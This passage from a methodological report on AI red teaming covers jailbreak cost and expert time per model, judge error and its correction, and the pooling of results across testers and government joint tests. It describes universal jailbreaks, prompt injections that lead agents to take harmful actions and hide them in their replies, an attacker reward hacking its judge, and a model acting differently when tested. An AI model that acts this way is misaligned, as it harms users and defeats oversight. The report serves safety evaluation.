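The studies so far measured the attack budget by counting attempts or interactions. These counts are easy to record and adequate for comparing similar programs, but much less useful for comparing programs with people. Every alternative measure also leaves something out.

| Unit of budget | What the unit leaves out |
|---|---|
| Attempts | The thought and computation behind each attempt |
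| Tokens | A person's thinking, which uses none |
| Computing time | A person's work, and the quality of the attacking program |
| Elapsed time | The number of people or programs working in parallel |
| Expert hours | The experts' skill, and the work that their tools do |
| Money | Differences in pay and prices, and earlier development costs |
| Number of people | How long and how seriously each person tries |

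On Crucible, automation took about 40 times as many attempts per solved challenge as manual work, but each attempt cost far less. Tokens are a better measure of a program's effort than attempts, which vary in length, but they can't sensibly measure a person's effort. OpenAI used tokens in one comparison between GPT-Red and an ordinary model.

Human and automated attacks can both be budgeted in money, since it pays for experts and computing, but the price of human effort depends on how the organisers pay for it. In the competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, the prize money came to about 15 cents per attempt. Most competitors won little or nothing, so the prizes were far below the market price of their time. The seven experts who attacked the defence that turns text into images cost about $140 an hour.

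For automated attacks, the most detailed figures on attack budgets come from FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as role-play frames and text encodings, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations on each model, plus 500 assembled by experts. The attacks' goals concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and explosive weapons, as well as cyberattacks. The researchers counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the goals in at least one of these areas.

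| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Cost per universal jailbreak by random search | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | about $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | about $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | none found | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | none found | 0 |

The totals understate the experts' advantage, because they tried half as many combinations as the random search. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the experts' combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, a ratio of about 12. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the ratio was about 26. The experts had mostly dropped the building blocks that don't work, and their skill made the search much more efficient. It didn't reveal a new kind of failure, because their combinations succeeded in the same areas where random search had already found weaknesses.

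The prices of $58 and $278 apply to someone who already has the toolkit and searches at random. They exclude the cost of the experts' knowledge, so they can't be used to tell whether hiring an expert is cheaper per jailbreak than running more random combinations. For the two models without a known universal jailbreak, Timm and colleagues calculated a probable minimum cost of finding one by random search, if one exists, but the true cost could be far higher.

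They also excluded every attack that learns from the target's responses. An attacker who adapts could find a jailbreak for less, or succeed on a model where every fixed combination failed. The price is therefore best used to compare models under the same simple attack. It works well for this because other reasonable ways of calculating it changed the dollar figures but not the order of the models.

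### How long experts need to defeat safeguards

UK AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025, it had found one for every system it had tested.

For two leading models released six months apart, the time experts needed to obtain help with biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, roughly a 40-fold increase. A publicly known attack worked on the first model. For the second, the experts had to invent a new one, and UK AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

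Two timings are a small sample, and the time to a first success varies a lot by chance. If an expert has the same chance of success in every minute, the times for two equally strong systems will differ by a factor of 40 or more in about one comparison in 20. A difference between 5 and 7 hours would therefore mean very little. The move from a known attack to a new one is independent evidence that the second model was harder to break.

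The improvement was also uneven. UK AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent models, and that safeguards were often much easier to bypass for requests outside biology. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by UK AISI's Xander Davies, the same model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harms. Across the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models whose weights anyone can download were quick to break, because an attacker can easily remove their trained refusals and switch off any separate monitor.

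In the spring of 2026, UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. The security vendor Penligent reports that UK AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, released in July, in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones it learned of before the release, but UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

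Hours of expert time reflect a real attacker's effort more closely than the number of attempts does, but how much an attacker can do in an hour varies with skill, tools and access. UK AISI's staff are among the most experienced attackers in the world, reuse ideas from earlier tests, and have automated tools. In some tests they also had privileged access. As their tools improve, the hours needed to break the safeguards will fall even if the safeguards stay the same.

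No exchange rate between dollars, chip hours and expert hours would have predicted the result of one test of GPT-5.6 from the results of the others. OpenAI used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent chip hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in the GPT-5.6 models, while UK AISI's experts found some of theirs in hours. When Timm and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week after its release, none of their 1,500 combinations was a universal jailbreak. This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because OpenAI had fixed the reported jailbreaks before that test and the combinations couldn't adapt to the model's answers.

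The most useful unit for the attack budget depends on what limits the attacker in practice. If a company bans accounts after a few suspicious requests, the number of attempts matters most, whereas elapsed time matters more if the company can repair a weakness within a day. A criminal group with stolen accounts and plenty of computing power may be limited mainly by skill, in which case expert hours are the best measure. Testers can record the attempts, tokens, time and cost for each goal up to the first success, so that readers can plot the success rate against whichever budget applies.

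## How do errors in judging success distort comparisons?

Two testers who use the same goals, attack and budget can still report different success rates if they judge the responses differently. Wan and colleagues measured this effect by running eight automated judges on the 1,040 responses from their GCG experiment, half from Llama-2 and half from Llama-3. They had counted 48 successes by hand. The success rate for a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge.

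All eight judges agreed on 928 of the responses and rejected nearly all of them as successes. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes.

### What different judges can recognise

A programmed check tests for something specific, such as a refusal phrase in an answer or a forbidden command from an agent. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) used checks from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. They consider these checks accurate at detecting what they test for. But a check can miss an attack that succeeds in an unexpected way, and it can count an unusually worded refusal as a success.

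A language model can judge meaning, but only within the limits of its training and instructions. OpenAI's moderation service, one of the eight judges, has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were answers to requests for misinformation. It also scored each response without the request, and it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

Human judges are slower and more expensive than automated ones, but they notice when a model only appears to comply. In one case, a model agreed to explain how to make a bomb and then gave a recipe for a sauce, which the annotator counted as a failed attack. Annotators' knowledge limits what they can check. Wan and colleagues point out that someone with programming experience can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. Experts can settle such questions in their own field. Padmakumar and colleagues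 would have preferred human judges, but some of their goals required specialists.

| Judge | Cost per response | Can recognise | Often misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed check | Almost nothing | A fixed phrase or a specific action | The same harm in an unexpected form |
| Language model | Low | Meaning and context | Jokes, harmful-sounding nonsense, harms outside its instructions |
| Trained annotator | High | Evasion, parody, partial compliance | Errors in subjects the annotator doesn't know |
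| Subject expert | Highest | Whether instructions would work | Problems outside the expert's field |

The next table compares six of the eight automated judges with the human labels. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If two judges agree on a share A of the responses and would agree on a share E by chance, kappa is (A − E)/(1 − E), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

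| Automated judge | Successes missed (of 48) | Failures counted as successes (of 992) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with stated criteria | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, scale of 1 to 5, no stated criteria | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |

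Kappa is more informative here than simple agreement. The moderation service matched the human labels on 92% of the responses, but a judge that rejected every response would have matched them on 95%.

A judge's errors can also cancel out, leaving the overall success rate correct. GPT-4o with the five-point scale missed 16 successes and wrongly counted 16 failures as successes, so its total of 48 matched the human count. That total depended on treating any score of 3 or more as a success. When the researchers counted only scores of 5, as some published studies do, the rate fell from 4.6% to 1.3%.

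The human labels come from one person, so they are a reference point and not the truth.

### How closely do models and people agree?

Published agreement figures are often high, especially when the sample contains few borderline cases. In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026), GPT-4 matched the majority verdict of three people on 96 of 100 responses, a kappa of 0.92. The three people almost always agreed with one another (0.97), so these were easy cases. *RedDarwin* (2026) reports that two annotators agreed with a model judge on 95% and 96% of 100 responses. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama Guard 3 had a kappa of 0.90 on 97 responses, and all five of its errors were failed attacks that it judged successful.

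*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) tested its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on deliberately harder cases, using prompts where the judge had given different verdicts for two similar models. The researchers agreed with 91% of its verdicts on unsafe answers, but with only 79% of its verdicts on whether a model had refused a harmless request.

A judge's agreement with human labels can also depend on the target system, which is a bigger problem for comparisons. *MultiBreak* (2026) used a Llama Guard model to judge responses from five targets. The judge's kappa with human labels was 0.83 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.12 for Qwen3-8B.

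*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the worst results. Its researchers ran five attacks, counting the plain request as one, on four open models. People then labelled 6,642 of the responses that one judge had considered harmful. By the paper's counts, they found only 1,437 of these harmful, or 22%. (The paper attaches the percentages to the wrong groups.) The researchers then tested four other judges, including Llama Guard 3, on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On average, these judges were right less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

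The sample excluded every response that the first judge had rejected, and with them most of the plain refusals that judges easily get right, so judges may still be useful on a typical test. The result is good evidence that judges are unreliable on doubtful responses, and that a high kappa on one sample may not carry over to another.

### From judge errors to the observed rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it also counts as successes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attempts really succeed and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. It will count about 90 of the 100 successes and 45 of the 900 failures, for an observed rate of 13.5% instead of 10%. In general,

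expected observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that equal accuracy doesn't make a comparison fair. In their example, attacks on two systems really succeed 50% of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, however:

| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Expected observed rate |
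|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76% | 16% | 80% | 0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 16% = 46% |
| System B | 90% | 30% | 80% | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60% |

System B looks much less safe, although the two are equally vulnerable.

Judging errors also distorted the comparison between two models in the experiment by Wan and colleagues. GCG succeeded about equally often on Llama-2 (4.2%) and Llama-3 (5.0%) according to the human labels. The rates were 4.4% and 1.9% according to the HarmBench classifier, mainly because it missed 14 answers that Llama-3 gave to misinformation requests. They were 3.5% and 7.7% according to the moderation service, mainly because it flagged 32 refusals from Llama-3. A researcher who used only one of these automated judges could have concluded that either model was safer, depending on the judge, although the HarmBench difference was not statistically significant after correction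 for multiple comparisons.

Judging errors can also inflate the measured success of one attack more than another. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that attacks which add strings of nonsense to a request may produce more confused or invented answers, which commonly used judges tend to mistake for real successes.

False positives distort low success rates most, because more of the attempts are failures that the judge can mistake for successes. *ATTCK-R* (2026) estimates that its judge has an FPR of about 12% and a TPR of about 85%, and that the resulting error in its success rates is about 2.5 percentage points. The formula above gives a bias that small only if the true rate is between about 35% and 54%. If the true rate were 5%, the judge would report about 16%.

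### Correcting the rate

If people label a sample of the responses, a tester can estimate the judge's TPR and FPR and solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

If the observed success rate is 12% and the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, the corrected success rate is (12 − 5)/(90 − 5), or about 8%.

The correction becomes unstable when the TPR and FPR are close together, because dividing by a small difference magnifies every error. If they are equal, the judge's verdicts contain no information about the true rate and no correction is possible. If a judge is right 57% of the time on a balanced sample, its TPR and FPR differ by only 14 points, so a one-point error in the observed rate becomes an error of about seven points in the corrected rate.

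Low success rates are hard to measure even with a good judge. Suppose the FPR of 5% came from 5 mistakes on 100 human-labelled failures. The 95% confidence interval for the FPR is roughly 2% to 11%, and the corrected rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 11%, even if we know the TPR exactly. If the observed rate is lower than the estimated FPR, the corrected rate is negative. A tester can report that as zero, but it means the judge is too inaccurate to measure such a rare event.

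The error rates used to correct a success rate must also come from the same target and attack. The moderation service had a TPR of 27% and an FPR of 4.5% on the two Llama models together. Correcting each model's success rate with these pooled figures gives −5% for Llama-2 and 14% for Llama-3, which is far worse than no correction. The service's FPR was about 2% on Llama-2 and 7% on Llama-3, so the pooled FPR was too high for Llama-2 and too low for Llama-3. This strongly supports the advice of Chouldechova and colleagues to measure a judge's errors separately for each target.

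*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction. It multiplies the observed rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of its counted successes that are real. This removes false successes but doesn't add back the ones the judge missed. In the example with an observed rate of 12%, it would give 7.4% instead of 8.2%. A tester who can label random samples of both the counted successes and the rejected responses can estimate both kinds of error directly, without dividing by a small number. The sample of rejected responses has to be large if missed successes are rare.

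### When an attack exploits the judge

An automated attacker that learns from a judge's score may find ways to raise the score without causing the harm, a problem called reward hacking. Nasr and colleagues encountered it while attacking StruQ, a defence that trains a model to ignore instructions hidden in data. The attacker had to make the model print a target phrase, and its score depended on how likely the model was to do so. The attacker could write both the phrase and the text around it. It quickly learned to repeat a string many times, which raised the score because language models tend to continue a repetition. The higher score was therefore not evidence that the defence had failed.

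The researchers responded by checking all their attacks by hand. In their human competition, a program normally decided whether an attack had worked, but it sometimes made mistakes. Human judges ruled on the submissions that participants appealed. Appeals help researchers find missed successes with little effort, because the participants do the searching. They are much less likely to reveal false successes, which participants have no reason to report.

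Reward hacking also depends on how the attacker is trained. When Padmakumar and colleagues trained an attacking model directly on a single garak check, it wrote simpler attacks and exploited the check more often. They found no significant reward hacking when they trained it on many goals, with a language model judging each goal by criteria written for that goal. They also used different judges for some of the final tests, which is a useful precaution. On the goals used in training, with a language model as judge, the trained attacker's success rate was 85%, compared with 34% for the untrained model. On new goals, with garak's checks as judges, the rates were 29% and 21%. Both the goals and the judges changed, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the smaller gain.

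An attack can benefit from a judge's mistakes without learning to exploit them. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless responses as successes, an attacker who makes 100 attempts per goal and gets only harmless responses will appear to achieve about 63% of the goals. Best-of-N jailbreaking is particularly prone to this error because it can send thousands of variants. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks before the results were corrected for the judge's precision, and the lowest afterwards. The researchers recommend collecting several responses flagged as successes for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

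### Using more than one judge

Some harms have several parts that call for different judges. The prompt injection competition described by Dziemian and colleagues used a program, the "tool judge", to check for the harmful action and a language model, the "prompt judge", to score the agent's visible response. The prompt judge scored each response from 0 to 10 on each of one to three criteria, always including concealment. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both judges, 7 used only the tool judge and 2 used only the prompt judge.

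A response had to score above 7 on every criterion to pass the prompt judge. The organisers based this threshold on earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. The exact cutoff could matter a great deal, because the published sample criteria describe a score of 7 as a success, but a response with that score would fail under a strict reading of the rule.

The second judge also widened the gap between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the prompt judge, for an overall success rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, only about 24% of the harmful actions passed and the overall rate was 0.5%, so it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. Gemini's success rate in the competition was therefore 17 times Claude's, but it took the harmful action only about eight times as often. The smaller ratio is more relevant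 to a company that keeps and reviews logs of its agents' actions, since hiding the action in the final message would protect the attacker less.

Researchers can also use several judges for the same question. In MT-JailBench, Zhang and colleagues recounted the results of the five multi-turn attacks under their original settings, accepting only the successes that three judges all confirmed. The rates are shares of goals:

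| Attack | GPT-4o, own judge | GPT-4o, all three judges | GPT-5, own judge | GPT-5, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 49.1% | 81.1% | 20.8% |
| XTeaming | 87.9% | 72.6% | 56.6% | 37.7% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 12.0% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 64.8% | 24.1% | 19.0% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 43.4% | 35.2% | 25.8% |

On GPT-5, Foot-In-The-Door fell from second place to last. Foot-In-The-Door and Chain of Attack used more lenient judges than the other attacks did. A lenient judge may also make an attack weaker, because an attack that stops at the first apparent success may end before it draws out a more harmful answer.

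The stricter figures aren't necessarily closer to the truth. If three judges each recognise 90% of real successes and make independent mistakes, all three will recognise only 73% of them. Zhang and colleagues had no human labels for these results, so the experiment shows that the ranking depends on the judge but not which ranking is right. Judges can also be wrong when they agree. For several of the harmful requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously but consistently contradicted the human labels.

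### When people disagree about what is harmful

The correction formula assumes that each response has a correct label, but for some harms, informed people disagree about the label. Chouldechova and colleagues give stereotyping and hate speech as examples. They argue that a judge's accuracy has no clear meaning until researchers have defined success.

Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took their definition from earlier work or left it to the judging model.

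Careful definitions can also conflict. Wan and colleagues count instructions for making weapons as a success even if they wouldn't work, but count fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm. When asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two of the automated judges flagged it for violence, and two others treated it as parody. Someone who cares only about real-world damage might accept the parody verdict but reject the rule on weapons, since instructions that don't work give an attacker little help.

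Clear criteria can reduce disagreement. Three annotators who applied the written criterion in *JailMeter* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.86. In *ATTCK-R*, annotators reached 0.73 on whether a response was a violation at all, and the paper notes that even experts often disagree about whether a violation is mild or severe. But annotators who follow the same rule may agree closely even if other informed people would reject it.

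When annotators define harm differently, averaging their labels or taking a majority vote hides the disagreement. Testers can instead publish a separate success rate for each reasonable definition, or report both the share of responses that every annotator considers harmful and the share that at least one does. If one system has the higher rate under every definition, the comparison doesn't depend on which definition is right.

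## How can results from several testers and studies be pooled?

Suppose people and a program attack the same system, trying to reach the same 100 goals, with success defined the same way for both. The people reach 30 goals and the program reaches 50, including 20 that the people also reached. Several figures can summarise this result.

| Figure | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two rates | 40% | How often does one of these testers, picked at random, reach a goal? |
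| Best single tester | 50% | How many goals does the stronger tester reach? |
| Union (30 + 50 − 20) | 60% | How many goals does at least one tester reach? |
| Overlap | 20% | How many goals do both testers reach? |

A developer deciding what to repair needs the union, because the system failed on all 60 goals. The average better predicts how one more similar attacker would do. The overlap also helps estimate how many failures both testers missed.

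If a weak third tester reaches only 10 goals, four of them new, the average falls to 30% and the union rises to 64%, although the system hasn't changed. Adding a tester can never lower the union, because one tester's failure on a goal doesn't undo another's success. The union tends to grow with the number of testers, much as a success rate grows with the attack budget. A company that hires ten teams will probably report a higher union than one that hires two, and a reader who compares the two figures will penalise the more thorough company. The union also includes every tester's false successes.

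Maple and colleagues calculated these figures for PAIR, the attack that keeps revising its text. They made nine variants by combining three sets of instructions for the attacking model with one, two or three rounds of revision. Against Mistral-7B, the variants achieved an average of 39.7% of the 100 goals, and the best variant achieved 69%. At least one variant succeeded on 88% of the goals.

After one round, the three sets of instructions individually reached 19%, 17% and 24% of the goals, and together they reached 48%. If their successes were independent, the expected combined figure would be 1 − 0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76, or 49%, so they overlapped about as much as expected by chance. After three rounds, they reached 88% together, compared with an expected 93%, which suggests that some goals were hard for all three.

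### Weighting by severity and likelihood

The figures so far treat all goals as equally important. A weighted rate gives each goal a weight w and divides the weight of the goals reached by the total weight:

weighted rate = Σ (w for goals reached) / Σ (w for all goals).

Suppose 10 of the 100 goals are severe. The people reach five severe goals and 25 ordinary ones, while the program reaches 50 ordinary goals and no severe ones. If a severe goal has a weight of 10 and an ordinary one a weight of 1, the people's rate is 75/190, or 39%, and the program's is 50/190, or 26%, so the people now look more successful. The rates are equal if a severe goal has a weight of 5. The ranking therefore depends on whether a severe failure is more or less than five times as bad as an ordinary one, which testing cannot settle.

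Harm scales only partly solve the problem of pooling results. Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, had 17 people rate responses from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful"). These ratings rank responses by harm, but a 5 isn't five times as harmful as a 1. Many studies discard even the ranking. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) counts any rating above 1 as a success, so a mildly harmful response raises the success rate as much as an extremely harmful one.

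Weights can also represent how often people will attempt each goal, so that the result estimates the failure rate in actual use. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives expected harm, which is closer to what a regulator cares about. However, nobody knows the likelihood of rare disasters well. If estimates range from one request in a million to one in a billion, the expected harm from that goal is uncertain by a factor of 1,000, and it may make up most of the total. Reports should therefore include the separate rates with any weighted score.

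The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) shows that a single score can hide large differences between hazards. Without a jailbreak, the average rate of unsafe responses was 1.56% for violent crimes and 20.31% for sexual content. With jailbreaks, the rates for all hazards were between 14.78% and 22.66%. The rate for violent crimes rose at least ninefold, while the rate for sexual content fell slightly, to 17.67%. An overall average would show only a moderate increase.

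### Why 1,000 attempts may count as 526

If one person writes ten versions of the same attack, the results will probably be similar. Statisticians call such a group of related attempts a cluster. The correlation within a cluster, ρ, is 0 if the attempts are unrelated and 1 if they always give the same result. For clusters of equal size m, the *design effect* is

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the number of independent attempts that would estimate the overall rate equally precisely. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 1,000 attempts are as informative as about 526 independent ones. For an observed success rate of 10%, the margin of error grows from 1.9 to 2.6 percentage points.

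Large clusters reduce the information much more. If the same 1,000 attempts come from ten people who make 100 each, the design effect is 10.9, and the attempts are only as informative as 92 independent ones. Unequal clusters reduce the information further. In the prompt injection competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, 50 participants made most of the attempts, so the total number of attempts greatly overstates how much we can learn from the competition about attackers in general.

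Several responses to one prompt also form a cluster. In Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, for example, the model failed on 4 of 328 prompts (1.2%), with five responses to each prompt. If one bad response was enough for a prompt to count as a failure, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were bad, or 0.2% to 1.2%. Either denominator is legitimate, but counting responses doesn't make the test five times as informative. With a ρ of 0.5, the 1,640 responses would carry as much information as about 547 independent ones.

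Results can also be correlated across whole studies. Kaur considers a model that recognises when it is being tested and adopts a single policy for all tests. Every result then depends on that policy, so further tests can't provide more evidence about the model than knowing the policy would.

Shared goals are less of a problem for comparisons. If two systems face the same 100 goals, an unusually hard goal lowers both rates, so much of its effect cancels out in the difference. Van Doren and Ford used this design, sending each of 726 prompts to four models. In their analysis, the variance was 3.67 between prompts and 0.43 between raters. Adding prompts would therefore have improved the precision of a model's estimated overall rate more than adding raters.

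### A model with a term for each source of variation

Adding up all the attempts from different studies can give the wrong answer even when every study is sound. In this invented example, attack A does better than attack B against both targets:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, weak target | 90 of 100 (90%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |
| Study 2, strong target | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
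| All attempts added up | 190 of 1,100 (17%) | 805 of 1,100 (73%) |

In the total, B appears far better because most of its attempts were against the weak target. (Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.)

A *multilevel model* avoids the problem by estimating the effect of the target separately from the effect of the attack. For red teaming, a basic version would be

log(p / (1 − p)) = overall level + target + goal + tester + method,

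where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. The left-hand side is the log-odds, a scale on which effects can be added without pushing p below 0 or above 1. Each term on the right raises or lowers the chance. One goal may be harder than average, for example, and one tester more skilled.

The statistical model treats the testers as a sample from a wider population and estimates how much they vary. It then moves uncertain estimates towards the average. For example, a tester who succeeded in both of two attempts gets an estimated success rate somewhat above average, not 100%, while the estimate for one who succeeded in 900 of 1,000 stays close to 90%. The model handles goals and targets the same way.

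Statisticians have used such models for decades, and government bodies now recommend them for evaluating AI. A NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, shows how to use them to estimate the difficulty of test items and divide the variation in results among its sources. The UK's AI Security Institute developed a framework called HiBayES for the same purpose. The Institute warns that conventional methods don't account for uncertainty at each level of the data, which can make an AI model look more or less capable than it is.

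Published red-teaming studies have used parts of the four-term model. Feffer and colleagues included terms for the target, the kind of harm and the source of the instructions, but they had only one main attacker, so they had no tester term. *Same Model, Different Weakness* includes terms for 363 prompts and 18 raters. Van Doren and Ford also included terms for prompts and raters, but none for the 26 people who wrote the prompts. Ganguli and colleagues did estimate how effective each crowdworker was compared with the average.

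The estimates can also show how much the clusters matter. In the study by Feffer and colleagues, the variance between the five source texts for the instructions was 0.021 on the log-odds scale. At their average success rate of about 17%, this gives a ρ of only about 0.003, but because each text led to more than 4,000 usable responses, the design effect is about 13. For a conclusion about instructions in general, the 20,812 responses therefore provide roughly as much information as 1,500 independent ones. Even that number may be too high, since five texts are too few to estimate the variance well.

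Fitting the full model requires a record of every attempt, including the failures, with its target, goal, tester, method and result. The records also have to overlap, with some testers attacking more than one system. If Ana attacks only System A and Ben attacks only System B, no model can separate the effect of the testers from that of the systems.

Comparing people with programs is especially difficult because each tester usually belongs to only one of the two groups, so the comparison depends on how many people and how many different programs are included. GPT-Red may succeed far more often than hundreds of people, but data from only one program can't separate its own strengths from the advantages of automation in general. The statistical model also can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as greater determination among users who chose to automate.

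Adding the effects of target and method may be wrong, too. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, ran 30 jailbreaks on ten models. Against GPT-4, attacks that learn from the target's responses succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 45.0% for attacks that sample many candidates and keep the best. Against GPT-5.1 the order was reversed, with 26.8% for the first group and 50.9% for the second. A statistical model for such data needs an extra term for each combination of target and method, and enough attempts to estimate it.

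### Averaging published rates

Most studies don't publish every attempt, so an outsider may have only the success rates. *Meta-analysis* combines such results, usually by giving more weight to more precise studies. A random-effects meta-analysis also allows the true rate to vary from study to study, and estimates how much it varies.

Pooling works well in medicine when trials measure the same outcome, but it can't correct for mismatched definitions. Chouldechova and colleagues criticised the mismatched rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. Averaging them would give 60%, which doesn't estimate either quantity. A random-effects analysis would show large variation between the studies, but it couldn't convert one rate into the other.

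A better approach is to pool comparisons instead of rates. If each study tested the same two attacks on the same goals, with the same budget and judge, the analyst can calculate the difference within each study and average the differences. The number of goals, their difficulty and the choice of target then matter less. In the example of Simpson's paradox, this approach correctly favours attack A.

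Judging errors can still reverse the ranking of two attacks if, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, the judge's error rates differ between them. For example, attacks with true success rates of 30% and 20% could appear to succeed 19% and 27% of the time. Ten studies that used such a judge would agree closely with each other, but their ranking would be wrong.

Meta-analyses of attack success rates seem to be rare, if any exist. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) used a standard procedure for finding and selecting studies, but it discusses methods and datasets rather than pooling success rates. It also warns against comparing different applications by their success rates alone, which is reasonable given how much definitions of success vary.

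### Joint tests by governments

Testers can avoid many of these problems by agreeing on a procedure in advance. Government institutes have tried this in a series of joint exercises. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the first, a pilot led by the US, the UK and Singapore in late 2024. The network later changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) summarises a second exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

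The third exercise, described by Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, tested agents and involved participants from eight countries and the European Commission. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The organisers took most of the tasks from public benchmarks, adapted them for agents with simulated tools, and translated them from English into eight other languages. Each language had 156 tasks. Some tasks were openly malicious, some were harmless but exposed the agent to an injected instruction, and some were harmless requests that an agent could easily handle unsafely.

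Two unnamed models attempted each task once, and people and two judging models assessed the results. The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average according to the human labels (33% to 57%, depending on the language), and the smaller one about 23% (14% to 35%). One judging model disagreed with the human labels on 15% to 36% of the tasks and the other on 23% to 41%, and both were usually more lenient.

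Subtracting these pass rates from 100% doesn't give attack success rates, because an agent could fail even when no attack succeeded. An agent that ignored an injected instruction but refused the user's harmless task also failed. On the harmless but risky requests, an agent also failed if it couldn't operate its tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed because the agent couldn't carry them out. Seah and colleagues conclude that one overall pass rate is hard to interpret and recommend a separate rate for each type of task.

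Another weakness of the comparison between languages is that each institute labelled only one to three languages, and some annotators marked cases as impossible to assess more readily than others. A difference between Korean and French, for example, may therefore be a difference between annotators. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's labels for the English tasks. If several institutes had labelled a sample from every language, the labels would have had the overlap needed to separate language differences from annotator differences in a multilevel model. The tasks were also fixed in advance, so the exercise provides little evidence about attackers who adapt.

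In the other part of the exercise, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia pooled their results with HiBayES. They ran two AI models on 119 cybersecurity tasks from two benchmarks, with ten attempts per task, and varied settings such as temperature, tools and instructions. The best-fitting statistical model grouped tasks by benchmark and allowed the effect of temperature to differ between the two AI models. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect on success. Higher temperatures reduced the success of one AI model but not the other, and removing a single tool or changing the instructions made no significant difference. This part of the exercise tested capability rather than red teaming the models, but it shows that institutes in different countries can pool data from individual attempts.

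The network's *Best Practice* (2026) for automated evaluation recommends always using the same scoring criteria and judges for the models being compared. It allows more flexibility in prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may fail to bring out another's abilities. The guidance excludes red-team testing from its scope, but a similar choice arises there. Using identical attacks shows which system better resists those attacks, while adapting the attacks to each system shows which better resists a determined attacker.

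A competition on a shared platform is the closest equivalent to a joint exercise for human attackers. In the competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, attackers faced the same scenarios and rules for all 13 models, so the organisers could compare the models without combining published rates. CAISI helped to analyse the data.

### Rerunning the attacks in one environment

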